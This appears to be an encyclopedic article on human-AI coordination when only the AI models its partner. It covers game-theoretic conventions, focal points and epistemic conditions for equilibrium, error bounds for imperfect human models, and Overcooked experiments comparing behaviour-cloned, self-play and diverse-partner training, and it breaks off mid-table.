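# Human-AI Coordination When Only the AI Models Its Partner

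## What does it mean for only the AI to model its partner?

Human-AI coordination is the problem of getting a person and an AI system to choose actions that fit together in tasks where the result depends on what both of them do. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Neither cares much which side they use. Each only has to match the other's choice, and each knows that the other is trying to do the same.

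Now suppose a delivery robot replaces one of them. Its designers may have recorded thousands of pedestrians, so it can predict fairly well which way a person will step. The person may never have met such a robot and may have no idea how it picks a side. In that case, only the robot has a model of its partner, and its designers can count on only the robot to adjust. How far this can work is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties' choices. Most of the vocabulary also comes from that field.

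### Best responses and conventions

A *strategy* in game theory is more than a single move. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes it as a plan of action for every contingency that a player can observe. "Keep right" is a strategy in the corridor, and so is "wait until she moves, then take the side she leaves free". A *best response* is the action or strategy that does best against what a player believes the other will do. If person and robot must choose at the same moment, and passing is worth 1 to each and a blocked corridor 0, the game looks like this, with the person's payoff written first:

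| | Robot keeps to its right | Robot keeps to its left |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps to her right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person keeps to her left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In the corridor, "both keep right" and "both keep left" are both equilibria. Myerson explains that players could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would do better by departing from it. If a game has only one equilibrium, this argument is enough to predict what rational players will do. The corridor game has two, and the argument doesn't determine which one to expect.

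The corridor is a *common-payoff game*, in which both players receive the same payoff from every outcome. In a *general-sum game*, the payoffs are neither identical nor strictly opposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. At one restaurant the first diner gets 2 and the second gets 1, at the other these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different restaurants both get nothing.

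A wrong prediction does more harm in a common-payoff game than in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the worst the person could do and takes a branch where it expects 3 points. The person blunders, and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI assumes the person will choose well and heads for a branch worth 8. The person blunders again, and they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree, because assuming a perfect partner gives the AI no protection against mistakes.

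How sure a player must be of the other's action depends on the payoffs. If the robot puts probability *p* on the person keeping right, then keeping right earns it *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so right is the best response whenever *p* is above 0.5. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a game with a higher threshold. Both players get 3 if they both choose the first action and 1 if they both choose the second. If one player, Row-chooser, takes the first action and the other takes the second, both get −26; the opposite mismatch gives both 0. With *p* now standing for the probability that the other player takes the first action, Row-chooser should take it too only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which requires *p* to be above 0.9. At 0.8, Row-chooser should take the second action, even though both players would get more if they both took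 the first. Similarly, a heavy warehouse vehicle needs a far better prediction of the people around it than a light delivery robot does before acting on that prediction, because its collisions do more harm.

### What each expects the other to expect

What the person does may depend on what she thinks the robot will do. Lewis calls a belief about the event itself, such as "she will keep right", a first-order expectation. A belief about someone else's first-order expectation, such as "she expects me to keep right", is a second-order expectation, and so on. To predict her choice by retracing her reasoning, the robot needs to know what she expects it to do. She may also be retracing the robot's reasoning, and the robot may have to allow for that too. Lewis thought that people rarely hold expectations above about the fourth order, and that ordinary situations usually justify the lower ones directly.

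The highest level is *common knowledge*, in which both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Everyone can know the same fact without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late, though each may think that nobody else does. When one student announces it aloud, no one learns anything new about the teacher, but each now knows that the others know. The same entry describes a couple, Robert and Liz, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he also needs confidence in her confidence, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would be enough to stop this regress,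 but the argument does not show that it is necessary.

In practice people stop the regress with much less. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) gave coordination puzzles to people who could not communicate. Asked to name heads or tails, with a prize if the two answers matched, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York who had received the same instructions, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Seven out of eight people who imagined parachuting into an unfamiliar landscape picked the same bridge from a map. Schelling called such answers *focal points*. Some feature of the situation stands out, and each person expects the other to notice it and to expect the same in return.

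Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific, and he suspected that his respondents chose Grand Central partly because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. What stands out depends on who is looking. Two people lost on a circular plain may both walk to its centre, he remarked, but on an irregular one only somebody trained in mathematics would think of the centre of gravity. A robot whose training led it to choose a meeting place by some feature that people overlook would likewise fail to meet its human partner.

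Lewis built his account of convention on this kind of mutual expectation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his definition, a regularity in a group's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want everyone to conform provided that nearly all the others do, and there must be some alternative regularity that they would have wanted everyone to follow on the same condition. All of this must be common knowledge in the group. Driving on the right in the United States is the usual example. A driver who has seen almost nobody there drive on the left can infer that an oncoming stranger has had the same experience and expects her to drive on the right.

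If coordination required all that, a robot with a good model of pedestrians would be unlikely to coordinate with a pedestrian who has no model of robots. Many philosophers use Lewis's definition unchanged, but nearly every part of it has been criticized. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both attack the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge objects that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. For example, an isolated community may speak its language while believing that no other is possible. Without those demands, a *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if both players use it. A robot and a pedestrian who both keep right are using a convention, whatever either believes about the other.

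### Four ways to share the adjusting

Lewis's reasoning also allows for cases where only one player models the other. A player who is confident enough about what the other will do has a decisive reason to do his own part, and Lewis did not require that confidence to come from any particular source. He also noted that a promise can be so binding that the promiser will keep it whatever happens. The others then know what he will do and act accordingly, which in Lewis's view removes the coordination problem rather than solving it. Similarly, if a person always keeps right and the robot knows it, the robot faces a problem of prediction instead of one of mutual expectation.

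In *one-sided adaptation*, the AI models the person and adjusts to them, without requiring anything of the person's model of the AI. The AI's *human model* is its prediction of what its partner will do in each situation. One-sided adaptation is most plausible with a *stationary partner*, whose way of acting does not change over time in response to the AI's behaviour. An *adaptive partner*, who changes strategy in response to what the AI does, is harder to predict because the AI's own behaviour helps determine what it is trying to predict.

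One-sided adaptation is easy to confuse with other arrangements that look similar from outside. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor. A *fixed* AI keeps to its right whatever the person does, so she does all the adjusting. An AI that *follows* adopts the convention or goal its partner already pursues, so when she drifts to her left, the robot moves to its own left. An AI that *leads* commits to a convention or goal so that its partner comes to adopt it. For example, the robot pulls over early and stays there, and she takes the free side. In *mutual adaptation*, both partners change their behaviour in response to each other. They may settle matters quickly, or they may both switch sides at the same moment and block each other again.

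A fixed robot and a leading robot can behave identically in a single encounter, but the leading robot stays on course because its model of the human predicts that she will give way. If the prediction were different, the robot would act differently. Schelling describes a pure case of leading in which one of two parachutists can send messages but not receive them. He announces where he is, adds that his receiver is broken, and waits. The other parachutist can't make a counter-offer and has to do all the walking.

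Following fits the definition of one-sided adaptation. Leading is a mixed case, because only the AI does any modelling but the plan fails unless the person changes what she does. She may not need a theory of the robot to do that. If it is clearly keeping close to one wall, she can respond to its position. Whether easily read behaviour can make such a theory unnecessary more generally is a separate question.

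An AI that follows its partner requires less of people than one that leads, but leading can be useful because the convention the partner already uses may be a poor one. In a game given by Myerson, two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. It is an equilibrium for both to be friendly, and also for both to be aggressive. An AI that correctly predicts an aggressive partner does best by being aggressive too, so both keep getting 20 for as long as the prediction holds. If the AI alone were friendly, it would get 0 instead of 20, so being friendly could help it only by changing what the partner did next.

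The research literature does not distinguish one-sided from mutual adaptation very well. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed studies of people and agents learning together and found that "co-" sometimes meant "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". They searched for terms such as "co-adaptation" and "mutual adaptation", yet about 6 per cent of the papers they kept described only the agent adapting to the person. A paper labelled as mutual adaptation may therefore describe a one-sided design, though the figure does not measure how common such designs are, because the search was for two-sided ones.

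### Learning before play and learning during it

An AI can learn its model of a human before or during their interaction. Carroll and colleagues did all the learning beforehand. They recorded people playing with other people and trained a program to imitate the recorded choices, a method called behaviour cloning. They then made this program part of the game environment and trained the AI partner there by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The AI partner's policy no longer changed once it began playing with real people.

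Unlike the robot that always keeps right, this AI can still respond to its partner from one moment to the next. A strategy covers every contingency, so even a finished one can contain the instruction "if she goes left, go left". But the AI cannot revise the strategy itself when this particular person turns out to be unlike the people in the recordings.

An AI that updates during play can adapt to its particular partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested, as future work, learning several human models from different people, picking whichever best explained the current partner's moves, and planning against that one. They also proposed training a policy to adjust quickly to someone new. Both designs would still be one-sided, because the AI can revise its guess about the partner without the partner having any guess about the AI. Updating alone would not deal with a partner who is learning too.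 Carroll and colleagues' human model was stationary, and they pointed out that real people learn and adapt as they play.

### Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from a single game, *Overcooked*, a 2016 commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version designed to make coordination difficult. Two cooks share a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it onto a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players receive the same reward of 20 for each soup, so this is a common-payoff game. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by setting an onion on a counter. The researchers scored each pair by its total reward over 400 steps, so 200 points means ten soups.

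They used five kitchens, now the standard set, and each makes coordination hard in its own way:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks work in a confined space and easily bump into each other. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, and the pair do best if they divide the work accordingly. |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners of a loop and have to keep out of each other's way. |
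| Forced Coordination | Collisions are no longer a problem, but neither cook can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint plan. |
| Counter Circuit | The good strategy is easy to miss: pass onions across the counter to the pot instead of carrying them round. |

The Asymmetric Advantages layout shows how a bad human model hurts coordination. Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which the person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs onions. The layout makes the person quicker at filling pots and the AI quicker at delivering, so the best plan is for her to turn back for an onion while the AI serves the soup. Her position, however, suggests that she is about to pick up a dish and serve the soup herself. An AI that assumes she will play perfectly predicts that she will get the onion, so it goes for a dish too, and both end up doing the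 same job.

Coordination Ring poses the same problem as the corridor, but the layout is a loop, so the choice is between clockwise and anticlockwise instead of left and right. Agents trained by *self-play*, in which an agent is paired with copies of itself, usually expected everyone to move in one direction during any given part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained on the human model both followed and led, according to observations that Carroll and colleagues present as speculative. When it was bringing onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the route the person chose, but when it was carrying a plate to collect a soup, it insisted on the shorter path, even if someone was standing in it.

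## When is a correct model of the person enough?

Suppose the delivery robot has a correct model of the pedestrian, one that gives the true probability of each step she might take in every situation that can arise in the corridor. Suppose also that she is a stationary partner, so those probabilities don't change as she gets used to the robot. The robot can then treat her as part of its surroundings, compare all its strategies against her, and choose the strategy with the highest average payoff.

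Her beliefs don't appear in this calculation. She may think someone is steering the robot by remote control, or that it hasn't noticed her, but such beliefs affect the payoff only through her actions, which the robot already predicts correctly. Game theorists often treat human players the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who regards other people's acts as simply facts about an uncertain world, like chance events or natural disasters.

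The result is the best possible with that partner, which may be well below what two ideal players would get. Carroll and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents with a *proxy human*, a program trained on human play that stood in for a person. For comparison, they trained one agent with the proxy human itself, so its model of its partner was exactly right. Even this agent scored lower than self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, because the proxy human's mistakes limited what any partner could achieve.

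Common payoffs matter because a best response maximises the AI's own payoff, and that is sure to be the best result for the person too only in a common-payoff game. A car salesman who knows the most a customer will pay, for example, can use that knowledge to charge her more.

The argument also assumes that the AI finds its best response, which it may not do even when its partners are predictable. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports 1,000 games in which a language model played beside five partners who followed fixed scripts. The players paid into a common fund and risked losing what they had kept if the fund fell short. The model's play had the same expected payoff as a best response in only 186 games. In some games the best response was to pay nothing, but no model ever did so. Four of the models varied their payments widely with the kind of partner but hardly at all with the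 level of risk, which would have greatly changed what an exact best responder paid. This was not a common-payoff game, and the models may have been aiming at something other than their own payoff.

### What a wrong model costs

No model of a person is exactly right, so it is useful to know how much an error can lower the payoff. For a game played once, a short calculation gives an upper limit. Let *R* be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Let *d* be the *total variation distance* between the person's true behaviour and the AI's model of it, which is the largest difference between the true and modelled probabilities of any event. If the person keeps right 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 50 per cent, *d* is 0.1.

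For each of the AI's actions, let *V* be its true average payoff with this person and *M* the average that the AI calculates from its model. An error of size *d* can do no more than shift a share *d* of the probability from the worst payoff to the best, or the reverse. *V* and *M* therefore differ by at most *Rd* for any action. Now let *a* be the action that is truly best and *b* the one that the AI chooses because its model favours it:

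- *M*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*a*) − *Rd*, because the AI underrates *a* by at most *Rd*.
- *M*(*b*) ≥ *M*(*a*), because the AI chose *b*.
- *V*(*b*) ≥ *M*(*b*) − *Rd*, because the AI overrates *b* by at most *Rd*.

Together these give *V*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*a*) − 2*Rd*, so the AI loses at most 2*Rd* by relying on its model. With *R* = 10 and *d* = 0.1, the loss is at most 2.

The loss can be that large. Suppose that passing in the corridor is worth 10 and a blocked corridor is worth 0. The person keeps right 60 per cent of the time, but the robot's model predicts 50 per cent, so both sides look equally good to the robot. If it picks left, it gets 4 on average instead of the 6 it would get by keeping right. Now suppose that the person keeps right 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts 80 per cent. The error is the same size, but it does not reduce the robot's average payoff, because the robot keeps right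 either way.

The same error does more harm when the stakes are high. In Lewis's game with the payoff of −26, *R* is 29. Suppose the other player will take the first action with a probability of 0.8, but Row-chooser estimates it at slightly above his threshold of 0.9. He takes the first action and gets −2.8 on average, when the second would have given him 0.2. An error of about ten percentage points lowers his average payoff by 3, which is as much as he gets from the best outcome in the game.

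The limit of 2*Rd* applies to a single choice. In a longer game, one unpredicted move can lead to a situation the AI never planned for, and errors at later steps add to the damage. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives a condition under which a model of the person is close enough for such games. Its method trains an AI with a varied population of simulated partners, in the hope that a real person will resemble at least one of them. A person is ε-close to a simulated partner if, for every action, the ratio of their probabilities of taking it is within ε of 1. The paper concludes that the AI will then not do much worse with the person than with the simulated partner.

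How much worse the AI may do with the person than with the simulated partner depends on the length of the game. If the two are ε-close at every step, any course of play lasting *T* steps is at least (1 − ε)^*T* times as likely with the person as with the simulated partner. As long as no reward is negative, the AI's expected score with the person is therefore at least that fraction of its expected score with the simulated partner. For ε = 0.01 and the 400 steps of an Overcooked game, the fraction is below 2 per cent. Actual losses may be far smaller than this bound allows, but closeness at each step does not guarantee this.

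### Errors about opponents and errors about partners

The derivation of 2*Rd* doesn't depend on the other player's payoffs, so the limit also holds in competitive games. But in the two game trees from Carroll and colleagues, wrongly assuming that the person would play perfectly brought the AI 7 instead of 3 in the competitive game and 1 instead of 8 in the common-payoff game.

The competitive tree is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect opponent chooses whatever is worst for the AI. In the branch the AI took, that choice would have given it 3, and any other move could only give it more. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, recall John von Neumann's proof that every finite two-player zero-sum game has *maximin* strategies, which guarantee a player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. The AI's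 3 was such a guarantee. In the common-payoff tree, a perfect partner chooses whatever is best for both, so 8 was the most the AI could get from its branch, and any mistake by the person could only lower it.

Errors about an opponent can still do harm. The AI gained from its error because it had assumed the worst. If it had taken the same branch expecting a blunder, and the opponent had played well, it would have got 3 instead of the 7 it expected. Assuming the worst can also mean missing an opportunity. Brandl and Brandt note that game theorists have debated since the 1950s why a player should stick to an equilibrium strategy against a naive opponent, when exploiting the opponent's mistakes seems to require abandoning it.

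### A perfect model and a mediocre result

An AI with a perfect model of its partner can still end up with much less than the two of them could have had. In the following game, the person and the AI choose at the same moment, and each receives the payoff shown:

| | AI plays A | AI plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Person plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Person plays B** | 0 | 6 |

The person and the AI would both rather get 10 than 6, but the person gets nothing from A unless the AI plays A too. If she thinks the AI will play A with probability *r*, she expects 10*r* from A and 6(1 − *r*) from B. A is at least as good as B when 10*r* ≥ 6(1 − *r*), or *r* ≥ 0.375. If *r* is 0.3, she expects 3 from A and 4.2 from B, so she plays B.

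The AI may know that she will play B, that she would prefer the outcome with 10, and that she would play A if she were a little more confident. But if it plays A while she plays B, they both get 0, so its best response is to play B, which gives them both 6. Now suppose that the same AI meets someone who puts the probability at 0.4. She expects 4 from A and 3.6 from B, so she plays A, the AI does too, and they both get 10. The AI's model of the person is perfect in both cases, and the difference of 4 comes entirely from what each person believes about the AI.

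Once the person's behaviour is given, her beliefs don't affect the AI's best response, but they help determine how she behaves. In Counter Circuit, the Overcooked kitchen where the good strategy is to pass onions across the counter, a person who doubts that the AI will pick them up may carry them round herself. The AI's best response is then to fit in with her.

Planning for the worst would not help the AI either. Whether it plays A or B, the worst outcome is 0. If it randomized, playing A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, it would average 3.75 whatever she did. That is the highest average it can guarantee without a model of her, well below the 6 it gets by following her. Over repeated rounds the AI might move her from B to A, but in a single round she must choose before seeing anything it does.

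### What the person would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for their choices to form an equilibrium. They first observed that if two players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the other will choose, then each choice is a best response to the other, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only *mutual knowledge* of the choices, meaning that each player knows the other's choice but does not have to know that the other knows theirs.

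With one-sided modelling, the AI knows the person's choice, but nothing ensures that she knows the AI's. In the game above, the AI could at least match whatever she did. In other games, her ignorance can leave the pair outside any equilibrium. Suppose that she has to carry boxes through a heavy door, and that a robot can either hold the door or go on ahead. She must decide how many boxes to pick up before she sees what it does. Both receive the payoff shown:

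| | Robot holds the door | Robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes one box** | 4 | 3 |
| **Person takes two boxes** | 6 | 2 |

She expects the robot to go ahead, so she takes one box. The robot predicts this correctly and makes its best response, which is to hold the door. This gives them 4 instead of 3. But taking one box isn't her best response to the robot. If she had known that it would hold the door, she would have taken two boxes and they would have got 6.

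A player often has only probabilities for what the other will do, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a *conjecture*. They prove that in a two-player game, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. Their proof calls the players Rowena and Colin. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so any action he thinks she might choose must be a best response to what she expects. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The two-player result doesn't require common knowledge, but with three or more players, the theorem requires that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs.

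In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, the AI can know everything about the person that this theorem requires, while she may know none of the corresponding facts about the AI. Telling her those facts would not be enough to raise their payoff. If she learns that the AI is rational, has the same payoffs as she does and is certain that she will play B, she can infer that it will play B too. Her probability that it will play A drops from 0.3 to 0, so she still plays B. They now meet all the theorem's conditions but still get 6, because those conditions lead to an equilibrium without ensuring that it is the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar game in which both players are rational and each is correctly certain of what the other will do, yet they coordinate on an outcome worth 1 to each when another is worth 2.

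She would have a reason to play A if she knew instead that the AI predicts people accurately and matches their choice, because she would then be choosing between 10 and 6. She would need to know how the AI responds to people in general, which is different from knowing what it will do this time.

More recent theory requires players to know less to reach equilibrium, but it doesn't settle which of several equilibria they will reach. Brandl and Brandt assume that each player is rational, but not that the players know this about each other. They also assume that both players understand one rule, that the actions they consider plausible remain plausible when they discard the implausible ones. In almost all zero-sum games, these assumptions determine which actions the players may use in equilibrium, because there is only one equilibrium. In a coordination game with two good outcomes, the assumptions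 are compatible with either, and Brandl and Brandt leave the choice to convention.

Critics of Nash equilibrium have long asked how players who choose simultaneously could form correct beliefs about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one answer is that the beliefs come from a shared history or culture, especially in coordination games. Recordings of human behaviour can give an AI this kind of background, but a person meeting the AI for the first time has nothing equivalent. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, a car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. A person whose partner is an AI trained on human data is usually more like a buyer who has never seen the statistics.

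## Do agents trained on a model of people coordinate better with people?

Carroll and colleagues built their human model from only a few recorded games. Their Overcooked experiments tested whether such a rough model still helps an agent coordinate with people. Several later studies reused their kitchen layouts and recordings.

### A human model built from a few games

They recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After discarding incomplete games and pairs who scored below about what one person could score alone, they had 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, each lasting about 1,200 steps. They split these games at random into two groups and trained the human model on one and the proxy human on the other, so that the AI would learn with one imitation of people and be tested with a different one.

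Each imitation was a small neural network that received 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion, and gave a probability for each action. Some got stuck repeating the same move, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most imitations scored about as much as an average human player in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

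In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the AI began training with self-play, and the human model then gradually took over as its partner. Without self-play first, the AI often failed to learn to cook well, because a competent partner was already earning the reward for both of them.

Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by self-play alone and with agents from a population of three that trained with one another. With the proxy human, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than they did with partners trained the same way, and they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained on the human model did much better, coming closer to the score of the agent trained with the proxy human itself.

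### The test with 60 people

In a later user study, sixty people each played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. Scores differed significantly between the kinds of agent (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01; F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). The agent trained on the human model scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy human, which Carroll and colleagues attributed partly to people learning to work around the self-play agents' habits.

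They also suggested why the results differed between kitchens. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the human model was good, reinforcement learning worked well, and the agent outscored even pairs of people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent outscored pairs of people from only one of the two starting positions. From the other, it left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the human model was very poor, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behavior from its partner. This explanation fits the idea that accuracy matters, but it was offered after the fact, and the five kitchens differ in many other ways.

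The advantage over self-play is also less secure than it looks in the main figures. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the person seemed to be testing the AI or getting in its way. With those games restored, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), though the advantage over population training remained. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. Another asked about practice effects, because players always went through the kitchens in the same order. Practice can't easily explain a difference between agents, since all three groups used that order, but it may explain some of the differences between kitchens.

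### Planners that got stuck

The researchers also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error, which was computationally feasible in only two kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did very well with a copy of itself and far worse with the proxy human, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving with perfect efficiency.

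The planner scored higher when it had an exact model of the proxy human. When it used the human model from the other half of the recordings instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though the same kind of human model had helped the reinforcement learning agents.

The difference probably comes from how the planner used the model. To keep the computation manageable, Carroll and colleagues made the human model and the proxy human always take their most likely action. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to step aside, and the partner's most likely action is to stand still. Nothing in the kitchen changes, so both make the same choice again at the next step. A partner who sometimes acted at random would eventually break the loop. The experiment therefore shows that a small error can ruin a plan when both players always make the same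 choice in the same situation, but not that planners always need an exact model.

### Was the human model just a source of variety?

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that training with a behaviour-cloned partner helps only by exposing the AI to more situations. Such a partner acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it might have this effect whether or not it resembles a person. But they argued that population training is also supposed to make agents robust, and the population agents failed in the same way. Planners can cope with any situation, and they still did badly when they used the wrong model of their partner.

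These arguments are suggestive at best. A population of three agents that learn to play together may develop very similar habits and so offer little variety. The planners never played with people. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to test this.

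*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) posed a more direct challenge. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because the agents never play with each other, they can settle on different conventions. The method saves three versions of each agent: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. It then trains a new agent as a best response to the whole pool of 96 partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting.

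The new agent coordinated much better when it had trained with partners of varied skill. The agent and a proxy human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with experts. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The new agent also did better with the proxy human than an agent trained on a human model, even though the proxy human and that model came from the same set of recordings.

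Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents and kitchens in random order. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001), and people preferred it as a partner. It divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The agent trained on a human model again beat the self-play agent (p < .001), which supports Carroll and colleagues' original finding. It did not differ significantly from a population-trained agent in soups delivered, but people liked it better (p = .003).

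So an agent can coordinate well with people without training on any human data. But the human model in this comparison was weak, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build it. Their result shows that training with varied simulated partners can work better than training with a model built from so little data. It doesn't show how the two methods would compare if the model were built from hundreds of games.

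### The spoiled tomato soup

Training rewards every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool for delivering soup. The partners differ in how, and how well, they do it, but none of them would rather do something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can go wrong in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make a soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more steps, so every agent in the pool learned to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup anyway. The Fictitious Co-Play agent then drops an onion into her pot, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

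Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give some of the simulated partners hidden preferences. A partner might get extra reward for picking up tomatoes, or lose reward for touching onions. They draw the weights for such events at random, train a partner for each set of weights, and remove partners that behave too much alike. They then train the final agent with the remaining partners and with others trained simply to score well. They prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward, but the proof does not cover people who adapt to the AI.

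Yu and colleagues tested the agents with a program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The agent trained with partners of varied preferences scored 277.9, while three agents whose training partners all pursued the game's own score got between 15.6 and 23.3. When the test partners were imitations of people, that agent was at best slightly ahead. Yu and colleagues found that these imitations covered only a narrow part of what real players did, so testing with imitations can easily miss a serious weakness.

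The agents differed less when playing with real people than with the tomato program. Sixty volunteers, in five groups with one kitchen each, first played freely and then tried for a high score. In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, and the other agents never did. It still put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. When people preferred onions, it scored about the same as the other agents, so its extra flexibility did little harm. However, the researchers had to choose in advance which events a person might care about, so the pool would still lack any preference they had not thought of.

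### New kitchens and blocked paths

In 2025, Jha and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained a single self-play agent on a great many computer-generated kitchens, and it coordinated well with people it had never met, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This supports the view that variety in training can provide much of the benefit of a human model, even when the agent trains only with itself.

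Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained in varied environments, but not with varied partners, in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several self-play agents across many kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent across many kitchens with all these versions as partners. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next step, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

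Seventy-three people played one 200-step game with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent and each of five others, in random order, in either the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit kitchen. The other five were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, three other methods that expose an agent to varied partners, and self-play across many kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all of them in both kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for them.

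Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners within a single kitchen. They pick a situation that came up during training, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and penalise a simulated partner for getting close to it. The partner is still rewarded for delivering soup, so it has to find another way. Blocking something essential, like picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually blocks such situations less often. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without the penalty.

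In the human study, 40 people played one-minute games in all five standard kitchens without knowing which agent they were playing with. Kang and colleagues compared their state-blocking agent with six others, including self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, self-play across many kitchens and the method from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training*. Another of the six, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), draws simulated partners from a generative model. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score with people in every kitchen (p < .001), the fewest collisions per soup, and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues tuned their agent's settings for each environment but used the published versions of the other methods, which may explain part of its lead.

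Kang and colleagues' tests between programs also bear on whether random behaviour is enough. They measured how each kind of agent scored with a copy of itself and with a stranger, meaning an agent trained by the same method from a different random start:

| Training partners | Coordination Ring: copy | Coordination Ring: stranger | Counter Circuit: copy | Counter Circuit: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
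| Copies of itself | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| Partners who sometimes act at random | 181 | 98 | 121 | 38 |
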